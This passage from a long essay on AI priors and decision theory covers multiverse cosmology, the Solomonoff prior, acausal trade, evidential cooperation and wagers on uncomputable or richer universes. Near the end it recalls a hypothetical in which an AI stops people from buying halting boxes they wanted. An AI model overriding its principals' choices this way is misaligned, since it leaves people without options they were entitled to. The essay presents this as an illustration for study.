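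Some experts had allowed for surprises of this kind. Fortnow reported on Computational Complexity (2018) that the complexity theorist Ryan Williams gave a 20 per cent probability to P equalling NP. The Exponential Time Hypothesis implies that P and NP differ, so to be consistent Williams had to give at least a 20 per cent probability to the hypothesis being false. Fortnow thought Williams's estimate for P equalling NP was nearly 20 percentage points too high, and the refutation doesn't show that Fortnow was wrong about that.

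Wrongly relying on the hypothesis would have done a planner very little harm so far. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that the algorithm only tries every combination unless the variables and clauses number at least 2^131071, far more than any computer could store. As with the million black ravens, the false belief and the true one lead to the same predictions about every case that anyone will encounter.

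The refutation is relevant to the physical Church–Turing thesis because that thesis is also an unproved conjecture with a good record. It gives no reason to doubt the theorem that programs cannot solve the halting problem. The refutation was also much easier to confirm than an oracle would be. Anyone with a proof checker can verify in finite time that the new algorithm beats 2^(cn) for every c, but no finite test could establish that a sealed box will always answer correctly.

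## The single-universe assumption, simulations and acausal trade

People can test a halting box by asking it questions and checking some of the answers, but no signal from another universe is likely to reach them. The evidence for other universes is therefore indirect. Physicists test a theory against what they can observe, and some successful theories also imply that a great deal exists beyond that.

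### Four kinds of multiverse

Tegmark (2003), in *Parallel Universes*, distinguishes four kinds of multiverse.

The least controversial is ordinary space beyond our horizon, the greatest distance from which light has had time to reach us. Measurements of the Big Bang's afterglow show almost no curvature in space, as we would expect if space were infinite. Maps of the galaxies look more uniform at larger scales, with no sign of an edge. If space is infinite and matter fills it uniformly at large scales, every possible arrangement of matter occurs somewhere. Tegmark estimates that the nearest exact copy of any given person is about 10^(10^29) metres away. But the flatness measurements do not establish that space is infinite, because a finite space a thousand times as wide as the region we can see would also look flat to our instruments, and it would almost certainly contain no copies.

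Other regions might also have different constants of nature. According to the theory of inflation, space expanded extremely fast in its first moments. In many versions of the theory, this expansion stops only in separate bubbles, which can end up with different particles and forces. Inflation has predicted several features of the Big Bang's afterglow. Some constants also seem finely adjusted for life. Tegmark writes, for instance, that there would be no stable atoms if protons were 0.2 per cent heavier. A large collection of varied bubbles would explain this, since observers could exist only in the suitable ones. But nobody has observed another bubble, and physicists still debate how finely tuned the constants are.

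Quantum mechanics suggests a multiverse of branches. Its basic equation describes every possible outcome of a measurement together, and Hugh Everett proposed in 1957 that all of them happen, each in its own branch. Experiments have found no departure from the equation, even for molecules of sixty carbon atoms. This fits Everett's view but doesn't establish it, because some rival interpretations predict the same results. Tegmark adds that an infinite space would already contain every kind of history found in the branches.

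His most speculative proposal is that every mathematical structure exists in the same sense as our universe does. Some of these structures would have completely different laws, including uncomputable ones. No observation directly supports the proposal. It appeals mostly because it would remove the need to explain why our laws exist and others don't.

### Testing a theory of a very large universe

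Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2026) argue in *Probabilistic inference in very large universes* that physicists can test theories in which everything happens somewhere, even though any observation seems compatible with them, by asking what a typical observer would see. Such a theory gives probabilities for whole universes. To get a prediction for one observer, they treat her as a random pick from everyone in those universes who has exactly the same memories and beliefs.

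In their example, a theory allows two universes. One has a probability of 1/3 and contains a single such observer, who is about to have a heart attack. The other has a probability of 2/3 and contains two, one of whom is about to have a heart attack. The observer's chance of a heart attack is therefore

(1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 1) ÷ (1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2) = 60 per cent.

An AI that ignored the number of such observers in each universe would get 67 per cent.

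The physicists James Hartle and Mark Srednicki object that no observation shows that we are typical. Azhar and colleagues reply with a thought experiment in which everyone at a conference wears a hat they cannot see, and 80 per cent of the hats are white. If all the guests assume they are typical and bet on white, 80 per cent of them win, whereas random bets win half the time. If we did not assume we were typical, no evidence could count against a theory of a big enough universe, because somebody in it would see whatever we see. Cosmologists already rely on this assumption. Tegmark explains that when they rejected a curved model of space at 99.9 per cent confidence, they meant that under that model fewer than one region in a thousand would show spots in the Big Bang's afterglow as large as ours.

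Azhar and colleagues consider it absurd to infer that a theory is more probable just because it predicts more observers. They also set aside infinite universes, where proportions depend on the order of counting. Half of the whole numbers are even if you count 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, but only a third are if you take two odd numbers for each even one. Cosmologists call this the measure problem. Until they solve it, an AI can use ordinary astronomy to learn more about very large finite universes than about infinite ones.

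### A short program that runs every computable world

The Solomonoff prior does not assume a single universe. *The New AI* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a short program that runs every possible program, and so generates every computable universe. It gives the first program every second step, the second program every second remaining step, and so on. After a trillion steps, the thirtieth program has had only about 931, but every program eventually gets as many as it needs.

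Schmidhuber's program becomes a hypothesis about observations only when extra instructions pick out one observer's experiences from everything it computes. Suppose the laws of our universe take 1,000 bits to write down. A program that runs only our universe needs those 1,000 bits, plus more to locate the observer. Schmidhuber's program contains no particular laws, but picking our universe out of its list also takes about 1,000 bits, and locating the observer takes the same number as before. If its fixed instructions take 100 bits, the total is about 100 bits longer than for the single-universe program, so it gets about 2^(−100) times as much weight.

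Less extravagant multiverses can have more weight than a single universe. A program that applies the same laws everywhere may be shorter than one that adds an edge at our horizon. Schmidhuber notes that people believe apples fall in distant galaxies, even though nobody can check, because a separate law for those apples would complicate the theory. He thinks Everett's branches simplify quantum mechanics in the same way.

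If two such programs print the same observations, no evidence will change the ratio of their weights. A forecaster doesn't need to choose between them, but an agent that cares about what happens in unobserved places must examine what else each program computes. AIXI has no reason to do this, because its reward is part of its observations.

Excluding a computable multiverse therefore requires a further restriction, such as models of physics that stop at the cosmic horizon, goals that concern only the observed universe, or a decision rule that ignores anything the AI cannot physically affect. Even without such restrictions, a prior over computable worlds covers only the computable part of Tegmark's Level IV multiverse.

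### Influence on larger universes

In *Beyond Astronomical Waste* (2018), Dai considers how our choices could affect universes much richer than ours. "Astronomical waste" is the value a civilisation loses by leaving its own universe's resources unused. Dai suggests that far more value may be at stake in richer universes, although people disagree about how much more a larger universe should count. If every mathematical structure exists, he thinks computers in richer universes are probably running many simulations of our universe, and the simulated inhabitants could probably leave some of them.

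Dai lists four ways the inhabitants of a simulation might get out. They might exploit a flaw in the computer's hardware or software, which could work even if the simulation were an accidental by-product of some vast universe. They might exploit a flaw in the simulators' psychology. The simulators might release them out of altruism, or for other reasons, such as wanting someone to talk to. Dai contrasts this with Nick Bostrom's better-known simulation argument, which is about descendants in a universe like ours who simulate their ancestors.

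We might also affect a richer universe without leaving ours. Suppose its inhabitants ask a halting oracle whether a program ever stops, and the program runs our history and stops only if our civilisation abolishes war. If they act on the answer, our choices have affected their universe, although nobody there ran our history step by step. Dai adds that superintelligent beings might work out our decisions by reasoning, without an oracle or a full simulation. A computable-world prior excludes the oracle but allows full simulation and reasoning.

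Dai proposes that a superintelligence descended from us should first determine whether the project is wise. It could then use some of our universe's resources to search for universes that our choices affect, and work out which choices would have the best results there. But it might overlook larger universes, miscalculate what influencing them is worth, or not know how to value the unfamiliar things they contain. Dai thinks no empirical feedback would reveal such mistakes, so he wants AIs whose skill at philosophy keeps pace with their other abilities.

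He is unsure whether this is a form of Pascal's mugging, in which someone demands money in return for a tiny chance of an enormous reward. He replies that he is not asking anyone to pay, only to reach a position from which they could work out the right answer. That is a fair reply to the charge of recklessness, but it does not show that the search would find anything useful. Simulators who punish an action are as easy to imagine as simulators who reward it. Unless the AI has evidence about which are more common, the two possibilities cancel out.

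If simulations of an agent exist, the agent also has to decide how much they count. In 2010 Dai argued against assigning a probability to being one copy or another. He suggested that an agent consider itself to be all of its copies and decide for all of them. The agent might still act mostly for the unsimulated copy, if that copy's decisions have the most important consequences.

Suppose one action is worth 10 through the unsimulated copy and nothing through the simulated ones, while another is worth 6 through the unsimulated copy and 7 through the simulated ones. An AI that counts only the unsimulated copy prefers the first action, by 10 to 6, while an AI that counts both kinds equally prefers the second, by 13 to 10.

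About fifteen years later, Dai now considered the two kinds of influence roughly equally important. He thought universes with far more computing power probably exist and that simulators could have many motives, including entertainment and curiosity about aliens. He also thought that his own good fortune was more likely in a simulation, and that our civilisation was handling AI badly enough to reduce the value of trying to influence unsimulated reality. He calls the new weighting his best guess. The argument from good fortune seems the weakest, since some people are lucky in any universe.

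### Trade without contact

Agents in separate universes might also cooperate. Suppose two AIs, A and B, each have a resource that can produce either 1 unit of value by its owner's standards or 3 units by the other AI's. Each cares about what happens in both universes, but they can never communicate. The table gives the value to A first, then the value to B.

| | B helps A | B helps itself |
|---|---|---|
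| A helps B | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A helps itself | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets 1 unit more by helping itself. But if both AIs reason this way, each ends up with 1 unit instead of 3. People can often solve such problems with contracts or repeated dealings, but neither is possible here. In acausal trade, each AI predicts how the other makes decisions and helps only if the other would help in return.

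A must then predict B, which is predicting A, and so on for ever. Oesterheld, in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (2017), cites work by Barasz and colleagues showing that programs can sometimes avoid this loop. One solution uses mathematical proof:

1. Each AI has the other's source code, and helps if it finds a proof that the other will help.
2. If there were a proof that both help, each AI would find it, and both would help.
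3. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "if this statement has a proof, then it is true" can also prove the statement itself.
4. There is therefore a proof that both help. Each AI finds it and helps.

An AI cannot obtain the source code of a machine in another universe, so it would have to infer what kinds of AI other civilisations tend to build and how those AIs reason about strangers.

### Evidential cooperation

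Oesterheld's own proposal, now called evidential cooperation in large worlds, relies on similarity between agents and needs no such detailed model. He adapts a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people who think alike each choose in private whether to add 2 dollars to each other player's winnings or 5 dollars to their own. A player earns more by taking the 5 dollars, whatever the others do. But each player gets 19 × 2 = 38 dollars if everyone gives, and only 5 dollars if everyone takes.

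If the players are exact copies in identical situations, they will all choose the same way, so a player who gives can expect 38 dollars. Her choice does not cause the others to give, but it is evidence about what people who think like her do. Even if the players are not exact copies, giving increases her expected winnings if each of the others is more likely to give when she does, by more than 5 ÷ 38, or about 13 percentage points. When Hofstadter put a similar choice to twenty friends and colleagues, fourteen refused to cooperate.

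Oesterheld thinks such similarity is usually too weak to matter on Earth, where people have better evidence about each other. But in a large universe, weak similarities can add up. Suppose 99.99 per cent of agents are unlike us in the relevant way, but a billion others are each 1 percentage point more likely to cooperate if we do. If we cooperate, we can expect 10 million more of them to do so.

Cooperating agents serve distant agents' values when this does little harm to their own goals. They need not help the same agents that helped them. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a civilisation that cares about suffering has already removed nearly all of it nearby. It could remove a little more, worth 1 unit, or create a society with art and science, worth 100 units to agents elsewhere who value such things. Its choice to create the society would be evidence that art-lovers in worlds full of suffering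 will act to reduce that suffering.

Knowing more about a partner helps acausal trade but can undermine evidential cooperation. If a player already knows what the other players chose, her own choice provides no further evidence about them. A comment on *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a page of replies to common objections, tentatively draws the same contrast.

### What an AI with a one-world prior gets wrong

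In the example of the two AIs, let q be the probability that B exists. Let r be the increase in B's chance of helping, if B exists, when A helps, and let g be the value of B's help to A. Helping costs A 1 unit, so it is worthwhile if

q × r × g > 1.

With q = 0.8, r = 0.6 and g = 3, the left side is 1.44, so A gains 0.44 units on average by helping. An AI refuses to help if it sets any of the three to 0. An AI that assumes a single universe sets q to 0, one that believes in B but counts only what it causes sets r to 0, and one that cares only about its own universe sets g to 0. Only the first is wrong about what exists, so more evidence about other universes would not change what the other two do.

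An AI with a one-world prior also miscounts its copies. It would ignore the simulated copies in the kind of decision Dai describes, and would never consider that several observers might share its memories, as in the heart-attack example. Its forecasts may still be excellent, because it never observes what it lost by refusing to cooperate.

A can also make the opposite mistake. If B does not exist and A sets q to 0.8, A wastes 1 unit every time it helps. In either case, A never receives a reply that would correct the error.

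### Whether the benefits are real

Many decision theorists think r should always be 0 here. According to causal decision theory, an agent should count only the effects of its choice, and A's choice has no effect in B's universe. In a survey Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent of philosophers took the causal side in Newcomb's problem, the standard test case, and about 20 per cent the other side.

A medical example seems to favour the causal side. Suppose a gene makes people chew gum and also gives them fatal throat abscesses. Chewing gum lowers the death rate from 99 to 89 per cent among people with the gene, and from 11 to 8 per cent among people without it. But most chewers have the gene, so the overall death rate is far higher among chewers. Someone who treats their own choice as evidence might therefore give up gum, even though chewing it would help. Oesterheld replies that a gene influencing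 a choice is different from two agents following the same reasoning. Also, a person who decides by thinking about the study may learn little about their genes from the decision, because the gene presumably works through an unreasoned desire for gum.

The page of replies also describes a wager that MacAskill and colleagues proposed in 2021. If evidential decision theory is right, an agent's choices matter far more, because so many others decide as it does. Even someone who gives the theory only a 10 per cent probability should then accept a loss of 1 for a possible gain of 1,000. But *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* concedes that this becomes a form of Pascal's mugging for anyone very confident in causal decision theory.

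Weak correlation is a more serious problem than Oesterheld's example of a billion agents makes it seem, because some of those agents share the AI's values. Suppose a million agents share A's values and another million share B's, all with the same options as before. Suppose also that A's helping is evidence that an extra 1 per cent of each group will help the other side. By A's values, the gain from B's group is 3 × 10,000 units and the loss from A's own group is about 10,000, so helping is worthwhile. If only an extra 0.1 per cent of B's group would help, the gain falls to 3,000 while the loss is still about 10,000. A should then help itself, and making both groups a million times larger would not change that.

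In *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, evidential cooperation may not change what people or early AIs should do, and DiGiovanni thinks the same probably applies to advanced superintelligences.

Willing partners would also have to settle on a compromise without talking. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (Treutlein, 2023) treats this as a bargaining problem in which agents are uncertain about each other's values and circumstances. Infinite universes add another difficulty, because if infinitely many copies of an agent each gain one dollar, ordinary arithmetic gives the same total as if they each gained two. The Center on Long-Term Risk has supported some research on these questions, but according to its *Overview*, the subject is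 not a current priority.

Belief in distant agents could also make an AI easier to exploit. Suppose B commits to destroying something A values unless A works for B's goals. The threat can only influence A if A predicts it, and B gains nothing by making it unless A would give in. B therefore has no reason to threaten an AI that assigns zero probability to B's existence, but does have a reason to threaten one that models B in detail and yields to avoid the larger loss. An AI could refuse all threats and still accept trades, but without an agreed starting point it may be hard to distinguish an offer to help from a threat to withhold help.

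A simpler danger is that an AI might waste effort, either by spending large amounts of computing power modelling partners that do not exist or by serving values it has guessed wrongly. Oesterheld warns that if designers built distant agents' values directly into an AI and the theory turned out to be false, the result would be much worse than if they had used their own values. He sees advantages in letting the AI work out any compromise for itself, since it could then stop if it discovered that the other agents did not exist.

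## The argument that most attainable value lies in the excluded worlds

In the trading example, the AI that assumed a single universe gave up less than half a unit of value. Treutlein (2018), in *A wager against Solomonoff induction*, argues that an AI could lose immensely more by excluding uncomputable worlds. Like Pascal's wager on the existence of God, the argument combines a probability that may be tiny with a reward that may be infinite. It goes roughly as follows:

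1. A universe is a set of "value locations", each of which can hold a finite amount of value, such as one happy life.
2. A computable universe has countably many value locations. In other words, one could list them as first, second, third and so on, even if the list never ended.
3. An uncomputable universe might have uncountably many, which is too many for any such list.
4. An AI should give universes of this kind some probability above zero.
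5. The AI's choices could affect the value in them, either because it lives in one or because it trades acausally with agents who do.
6. Uncountably many locations can hold more value than countably many.
7. An AI with the Solomonoff prior ignores these universes, so it could miss most of the value it might have attained.

### Computable does not quite mean countable

The endless strings of 0s and 1s are uncountable, since the diagonal argument described earlier shows that every list of them leaves some out.

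Many uncomputable universes are countable. The universe of Dai's aliens, for example, might contain only a few billion people and some halting boxes, so this wager gives an AI no reason to take the boxes seriously.

Ordinary space could hold only countably many people without overlap, even if it were continuous and infinite. Continuous space has uncountably many points, but a person takes up a volume, and any volume includes a point whose coordinates are all fractions. One can list those points, and people who don't overlap would each contain a different one. The wager needs much stranger physics, in which something the size of a point could have a life worth living.

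A computable universe can contain uncountable value if value belongs to whole lives. Suppose a short program runs forever and splits every observer in two at each step, with one going left and the other right. It produces only countably many moments of experience, but each endless life follows a different infinite sequence of lefts and rights, so there are uncountably many lives. An AI that valued each whole life separately could therefore find uncountable value in a universe that the Solomonoff prior includes.

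### Whether the probability must be above zero

Nobody has shown that an uncountable universe is contradictory, and no evidence can raise a prior of zero. That is a good reason to avoid zero, but consistency alone does not guarantee a hypothesis a positive probability. At most ten rival hypotheses can each have a probability of a tenth or more, at most a hundred can each have a hundredth or more, and so on. A prior can therefore give positive probabilities to only countably many rivals, and if there are uncountably many, most must get zero.

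An AI could still reserve 1 per cent of its prior for some describable class of uncountable universes. As with the halting boxes, this would add at most 0.015 bits to its total log loss, so the fourth step is easy to accept.

The problem with this argument is that it works for any probability above zero. If the reward is infinite, a probability of one in a million leads to the same choice as one in 10^1000, and evidence that made uncountable universes a billion times less likely would not change that choice.

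### Whether an AI could reach the value

Value is attainable only if it depends on what the AI does. Even if we live in an uncountable universe, no known physical process would let a finite action by the AI affect uncountably many locations.

The alternative is acausal trade. Treutlein sees possible gains from trade between agents in countable and uncountable universes. Suppose an agent in an uncountable universe cares strongly about what ordinary universes are like, and not at all about how many lives its own contains. An AI in our universe could improve it by that agent's standards, and in return the agent could create more happy lives than our universe has room for.

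In the earlier example, helping was worthwhile if q × r × g was more than 1, where q was the probability that the partner exists, r the increase in its chance of helping, and g the value of its help. If g is infinite, any positive q and r are enough. If r is zero, as causal decision theorists believe, no value of g makes helping worthwhile. A larger reward therefore makes the dispute about acausal trade more important but doesn't settle it.

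### Comparing infinite totals

The sixth step does not follow from ordinary addition. If every location holds 1 unit, the total is infinite in both kinds of universe, and arithmetic provides no way to rank one infinite total above the other.

An AI could instead compare the sizes of the two sets of locations. Mathematicians count two sets as equally large if their members can be paired one to one, and by this standard the uncountable set is larger. But by the same standard, a line two metres long has no more points than a line one metre long, because each point x on the short line pairs with the point 2x on the long one. An AI that counted like this would see no benefit in filling the second metre with happy lives. It could measure length instead, but any countable set of points has a total length of zero, so a universe with countably many locations would be worth nothing.

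Risk makes the comparison harder. In the St Petersburg game, a player wins 2 units with probability 1/2, 4 with probability 1/4, 8 with probability 1/8 and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, which is therefore infinite. A gamble that offers a 1 per cent chance of playing this game, with winnings in years of happy life, and a 99 per cent chance of a billion years of torture also has infinite expected value. The same is true if the two percentages are swapped, so an agent that compared only expected values would be indifferent between the two gambles.

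*Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* develops a theory of choice that uses nonstandard numbers to handle infinite utilities. These numbers extend the ordinary ones, and an infinite number is larger than its own half. A 99 per cent chance of an infinite prize is therefore better than a 1 per cent chance of it. But any ordinary positive probability of an infinite prize still beats every finite prize, so the wager is as strong as before.

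The wager also has no stopping point. Georg Cantor proved that for any set, the set of all its subsets is larger, so there is always a larger infinity. If an AI gives some probability to universes of every such size, the argument for preferring uncountable universes to countable ones is also an argument for ignoring uncountable universes of any given size in favour of larger ones.

### A universe a trillion times richer

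Finite stakes avoid these difficulties. Suppose an AI can create 1 unit of value by using all the resources of our universe. It also thinks there is a one-in-a-million chance that a universe a trillion times richer exists and is within its influence. It can use all its resources at home, or use 1 per cent of them to search for the richer universe. Searching leaves 0.99 units at home and, if the richer universe exists, adds all the value available there.

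| How the AI values outcomes | Stay at home | Search |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to total value | 1 | 1,000,001 |
| Total value, capped at 2 units | 1 | 0.990001 |
| Total value, capped at a million units | 1 | 1.99 |
| By measure, with equal weight for each universe | 1 | 0.990001 |

If value is linear in resources, the richer universe adds 10^(−6) × 10^12, or a million units, to the expected value of searching. Searching is therefore better, even though it loses 0.01 units in 999,999 cases out of a million.

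A low cap on value reverses the decision. If nothing above 2 units counts, finding the richer universe would add only about 1 unit, with a probability of one in a million, so the search is worth about a millionth of the AI's resources. If the cap is a million units, searching is again the better choice. An upper limit on value therefore defeats the wager only if it is low compared with the odds against finding the richer universe.

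Under the last method, each location counts in proportion to its measure. One way to assign measure is to halve it for every extra bit needed to pick out the location. Picking out one location in a universe with a trillion times as many locations as ours takes about 40 more bits, which cuts each location's measure by a factor of about a trillion. This cancels the effect of the extra locations, so the richer universe counts about as much as ours in total.

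The richer universe in this example could be computable. A short program can specify a very large number, and the Solomonoff prior gives weight to computable universes far more than a trillion times richer than ours, so an AI with that prior might also decide to search. If the stakes are finite, an uncomputable universe has to offer more, or be easier to influence, than the enormous computable ones the AI already considers.

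### How much a larger universe should count

Before he wrote *Beyond Astronomical Waste*, Dai tried to answer this in *Is the potential astronomical waste in our universe too small to care about?* (Dai, 2014), using the moral parliament, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord's model of how to act when unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory has delegates in proportion to its probability, and the delegates bargain. Before learning the size of the universe, the delegates for total utilitarianism, which values each additional happy life equally, would trade votes in a small universe for votes in a large one. If our universe then turned out to be small, they would have to keep their side of the deal, and its unused resources would matter less to the parliament's decisions. Dai also questioned whether such deals are appropriate, since nobody actually made one.

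*Beyond Astronomical Waste* suggests that if total utilitarians reject this reasoning, they could look for ways to influence larger universes instead. A commenter on the essay did not see why the expected value there should be orders of magnitude greater. He thought that larger universes do not have an overwhelming share of the total under measure-based theories, and that Dai might be making a mistake familiar from the two-envelope problem.

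How much more a larger universe matters than ours, on average, depends on which universe's value is held fixed, and this is easy to overlook. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the larger universe matters as much as ours and a 90 per cent chance that it matters 1,000 times as much. If we fix the value of our universe at 1, the larger one is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1,000, or about 900, on average. If we instead fix the value of the larger universe at 1, ours is worth 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.001, or about 0.1, on average, so the larger one matters only about ten times as much. Both calculations use the same probabilities, and neither hypothesis determines which value to fix.

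Dai replied that each way of assigning measure should have its own delegates, and that many of them would still care far more about richer universes. He pointed out that measure-based theories depend on how densely a universe is filled with valuable things. If our universe can support only 10^120 operations, more than 99 per cent of it might remain empty of value under many plausible measures. In the example above, the search would break even at a density of valuable things 10,000 times higher in the richer universe than in ours.

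Dai also asked the commenter to imagine a 50 per cent chance that our universe supports 10^(10^120) operations instead of 10^120. Dai thought over 80 per cent of the delegates who care about unused resources would consider the larger figure at least 100 times better. The commenter put the share at 50 or 60 per cent, and thought the other delegates would keep larger universes from dominating.

A figure of 50 per cent still leaves a large group that cares mostly about richer universes, so the two disagreed little about values and more about opportunities. The commenter thought other universes would be much harder to influence except by trade, and that with trade an AI's own preferences would hardly affect the worth of its resources. Similarly, a worker's choice between work and leisure depends on the wage, not on how much the worker wants the product. On this view, an AI that wanted influence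 over larger universes would first need something to trade, so it would try to secure the resources of our universe. Dai did not think trade was much more likely to succeed than the other routes he had listed.

### When expected values do not exist

The wager compares the value in uncomputable worlds with the value in computable ones. But if an AI sets no upper limit on how valuable an outcome can be, the computable worlds alone make its expected values infinite or undefined.

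*The trouble with unbounded utility functions* gives a short argument for this. Take a program that reproduces everything the AI has observed so far and then produces a universe with value f(m), where m is a number written into the program. If the fixed part takes C bits, the program takes about C + log(m) bits, so its weight is about 2^(−C) ÷ m. The expected value then includes the sum

2^(−C) × (f(1)/1 + f(2)/2 + f(3)/3 + …).

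If f(m) is 2^m, the terms grow without limit. Even if C is 1,000 bits, the term for m = 1,100 is about 10^27.

The mathematician Peter de Blanc (2007), in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, proves a general theorem. Suppose the AI is about to press a new button, the world will respond with a number, and the AI's utility depends on that number without limit. The proof uses a relative of the busy beaver numbers:

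1. Let B(n) be the largest number that any of the first n programs outputs when the button is pressed, ignoring programs that never finish. B(n) exceeds any given computable function for infinitely many n.
2. For each program that finishes, construct a hypothesis that agrees with all past observations and then gives a response whose utility is at least as large as that program's output.
3. The prior gives every computable hypothesis at least some minimum probability that a program can calculate. One divided by the probability of these hypotheses therefore stays below some computable function.
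4. B(n) exceeds that function infinitely often. Each time, the utility of the corresponding hypothesis multiplied by its probability is at least 1.

A sum with infinitely many terms of size 1 or more cannot converge, so a computable utility function has well-defined expected utilities under such a prior only if it is bounded. The theorem also allows the prior to contain uncomputable hypotheses, so adding them does not make the sum converge.

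A later paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009), extends this to an agent that acts repeatedly. If, for any level of utility, a program can find a series of observations that guarantees the agent utility above that level, then every policy's expected utility is either infinite or undefined. If a program can also find observations that guarantee arbitrarily large losses, every policy's expected utility is undefined. Such an agent could not use expected utility to choose between buying a halting box and refusing one, or between any other options.

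De Blanc assumes that the agent cares only about its own perceptions, which he acknowledges is questionable. This is like a person caring about seeing their family but not about the family itself. The theorem so doesn't apply directly to an AI that values distant lives it will never observe. Such an AI would probably have the same problem by the short argument, because its values would still cover describable universes of any size.

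Of the remedies he discusses, a bounded utility function may be the simplest, and it guarantees that every expected utility exists. Another is to consider fewer hypotheses, which is the opposite of what Treutlein recommends because it would exclude even some computable worlds. Unbounded values make the case for widening an AI's prior look strongest, but they are a poor basis for it because they also prevent the AI from comparing its options.

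### Making large claims improbable

An AI could keep unbounded values if it assigned low enough probabilities to extreme outcomes. In a comment on Paul Christiano's *Impossibility results for unbounded utilities*, Scott Garrabrant, one of the researchers behind logical induction, argues that most or all of the trouble with unbounded utilities comes from a mismatch between utilities and probabilities. If outcomes worth 2^n units have probability 4^(−n), each contributes only 2^(−n) to the expected value, and the total is finite.

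Yudkowsky's *Pascal's Muggle* illustrates this drawback with a version of Pascal's mugging. A stranger offers to use powers from outside our universe to save 10^(10^100) lives for five dollars. An AI could refuse by giving this claim a probability below 10^(−10^100). But if the stranger then snaps his fingers and a giant silhouette appears in the sky, the AI must apparently still believe that the offer is a fraud.

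Each observation that doubles the odds in the stranger's favour provides one bit of evidence, and overcoming that prior would take about 3.3 × 10^100 bits, more than anyone could collect. The AI would therefore be in almost the same position as the one in Dai's story, even though the probability it assigns is technically above zero.

The economist Robin Hanson proposed a less arbitrary reason for a low probability. If N people exist, very few of them can be in a position to decide what happens to all the others, so a person should assign a probability of about 1/N to being in that position. This cancels the factor of N from the lives at stake. The argument works best against muggers who claim that one person's decision is uniquely important. It may be weaker against acausal trade, where many agents could each have a small influence.

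Dai answers the charge of Pascal's mugging by saying that he asks people only to prepare. The strength of that answer depends on how much people must give up to do so. Most of the preparation is surviving, keeping resources available and getting better at philosophy, which people already have ordinary reasons to do. The commenter who disputed Dai's weighting agreed that someone torn between the two views should probably still protect our own universe's resources and decide later how to use them. The case for using 1 per cent of those resources on a search is different, as the table shows.

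### Accepting or refusing long odds

Philosophers call a theory fanatical if it always prefers a tiny chance of a sufficiently large good to a certain, modest one. Linear expected value is fanatical. The most obvious way to avoid this is to cap how much value an outcome can have, but Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* (2021) that every alternative to fanaticism has an unattractive consequence.

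In their story, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999, which seems a good trade. Next he offers a hundred years with probability 0.999 × 0.999, and he continues in this way. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10^50,000 years but has less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

Someone who accepts every trade gives up a sure year of life for almost certain death. To avoid this, they must at some point refuse a vastly longer life because the chance of getting it is slightly lower. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

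Hayden Wilkinson argues in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. One consequence of rejecting it is that the right choice can depend on how much value there was in ancient Egypt, or is now in distant galaxies, even though the choice affects neither. For example, if other galaxies already contain 2 units of value, nothing the AI with a cap of 2 units does in its own galaxy can change the value it counts. It would have to study unreachable places before deciding whether to help anyone nearby, and belief in a large enough multiverse would leave it with no reason to act.

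The designers could apply the cap only to what the AI itself adds. But suppose a million AIs can each run a search that uses 0.01 units and has an independent one-in-a-million chance of gaining a trillion units. If they all search, they use 10,000 units in total and have about a 63 per cent chance of at least one success. But each AI refuses, because its own expected gain under the cap is too small.

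These arguments weaken the case for dismissing the wager merely because its odds are long. They do not provide the other things the wager requires, such as a way to influence the richer universe or a reason to expect that influence to be good.

### Wagers in the opposite direction

Searching might bring enormous harm instead of a benefit, just as simulators might punish an action instead of rewarding it. For example, the AI might attract hostile attention or serve the values of an agent that uses its gains to cause suffering.

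The possible benefits and harms cancel only if they are almost exactly balanced. Suppose the AI assigns a probability of one in a million to gaining a trillion units by searching and 0.9 in a million to losing a trillion. If value is linear in units, the search is worth about 100,000 units. The chance of gain needs to exceed the chance of loss by only 10^(−14), a hundred-millionth of the one-in-a-million probability, to outweigh the 0.01 units the search uses. If the stakes are infinite on both sides, the expected value is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined.

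The trading version of Treutlein's wager has a partial reply. Agents who want something have a reason to reward those who provide it, so helping them seems more likely to bring benefits than harm. Pascal had no comparable reason to think that a god who rewarded belief was more likely than one who punished it. But the possibility of threats weakens this reply, since an agent that learns it can influence an AI may need fewer resources to threaten the AI than to reward it.

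No one can estimate probabilities about other universes to one part in a hundred million. An AI with linear values would therefore be basing its decision on errors in its estimates, and a slightly different prior could make the search its worst option instead of its best.

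## How a forfeited opportunity differs from an ordinary catastrophe

A catastrophe leaves things far worse than they were or would have been if the AI had not acted, while a forfeited opportunity leaves them no worse than that but far below the best attainable. Suppose a good civilisation that uses only familiar resources is worth 100 units, and that halting boxes or trade with distant agents could raise this to 1,000. A war that reduces the civilisation to 20 is a catastrophe. If the civilisation stays at 100 because its AI never considers the boxes, it forfeits 900 units.

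In Dai's story, people were ready to buy the boxes and the AI stopped them, so they are worse off than they would have been without it. If they had shared the AI's disbelief and never wanted the boxes, the same loss would have been only a forfeited opportunity.

Not everyone separates forfeited opportunities from ordinary catastrophes. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano said that he often thinks in terms of the expected fraction of humanity's potential that is lost, with no sharp line between drastic and moderate losses. By that measure, staying at 100 when 1,000 was attainable (a 90 per cent loss) is nearly as bad as falling to 20 in a war (a 98 per cent loss).

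### Bostrom's and Ord's classifications

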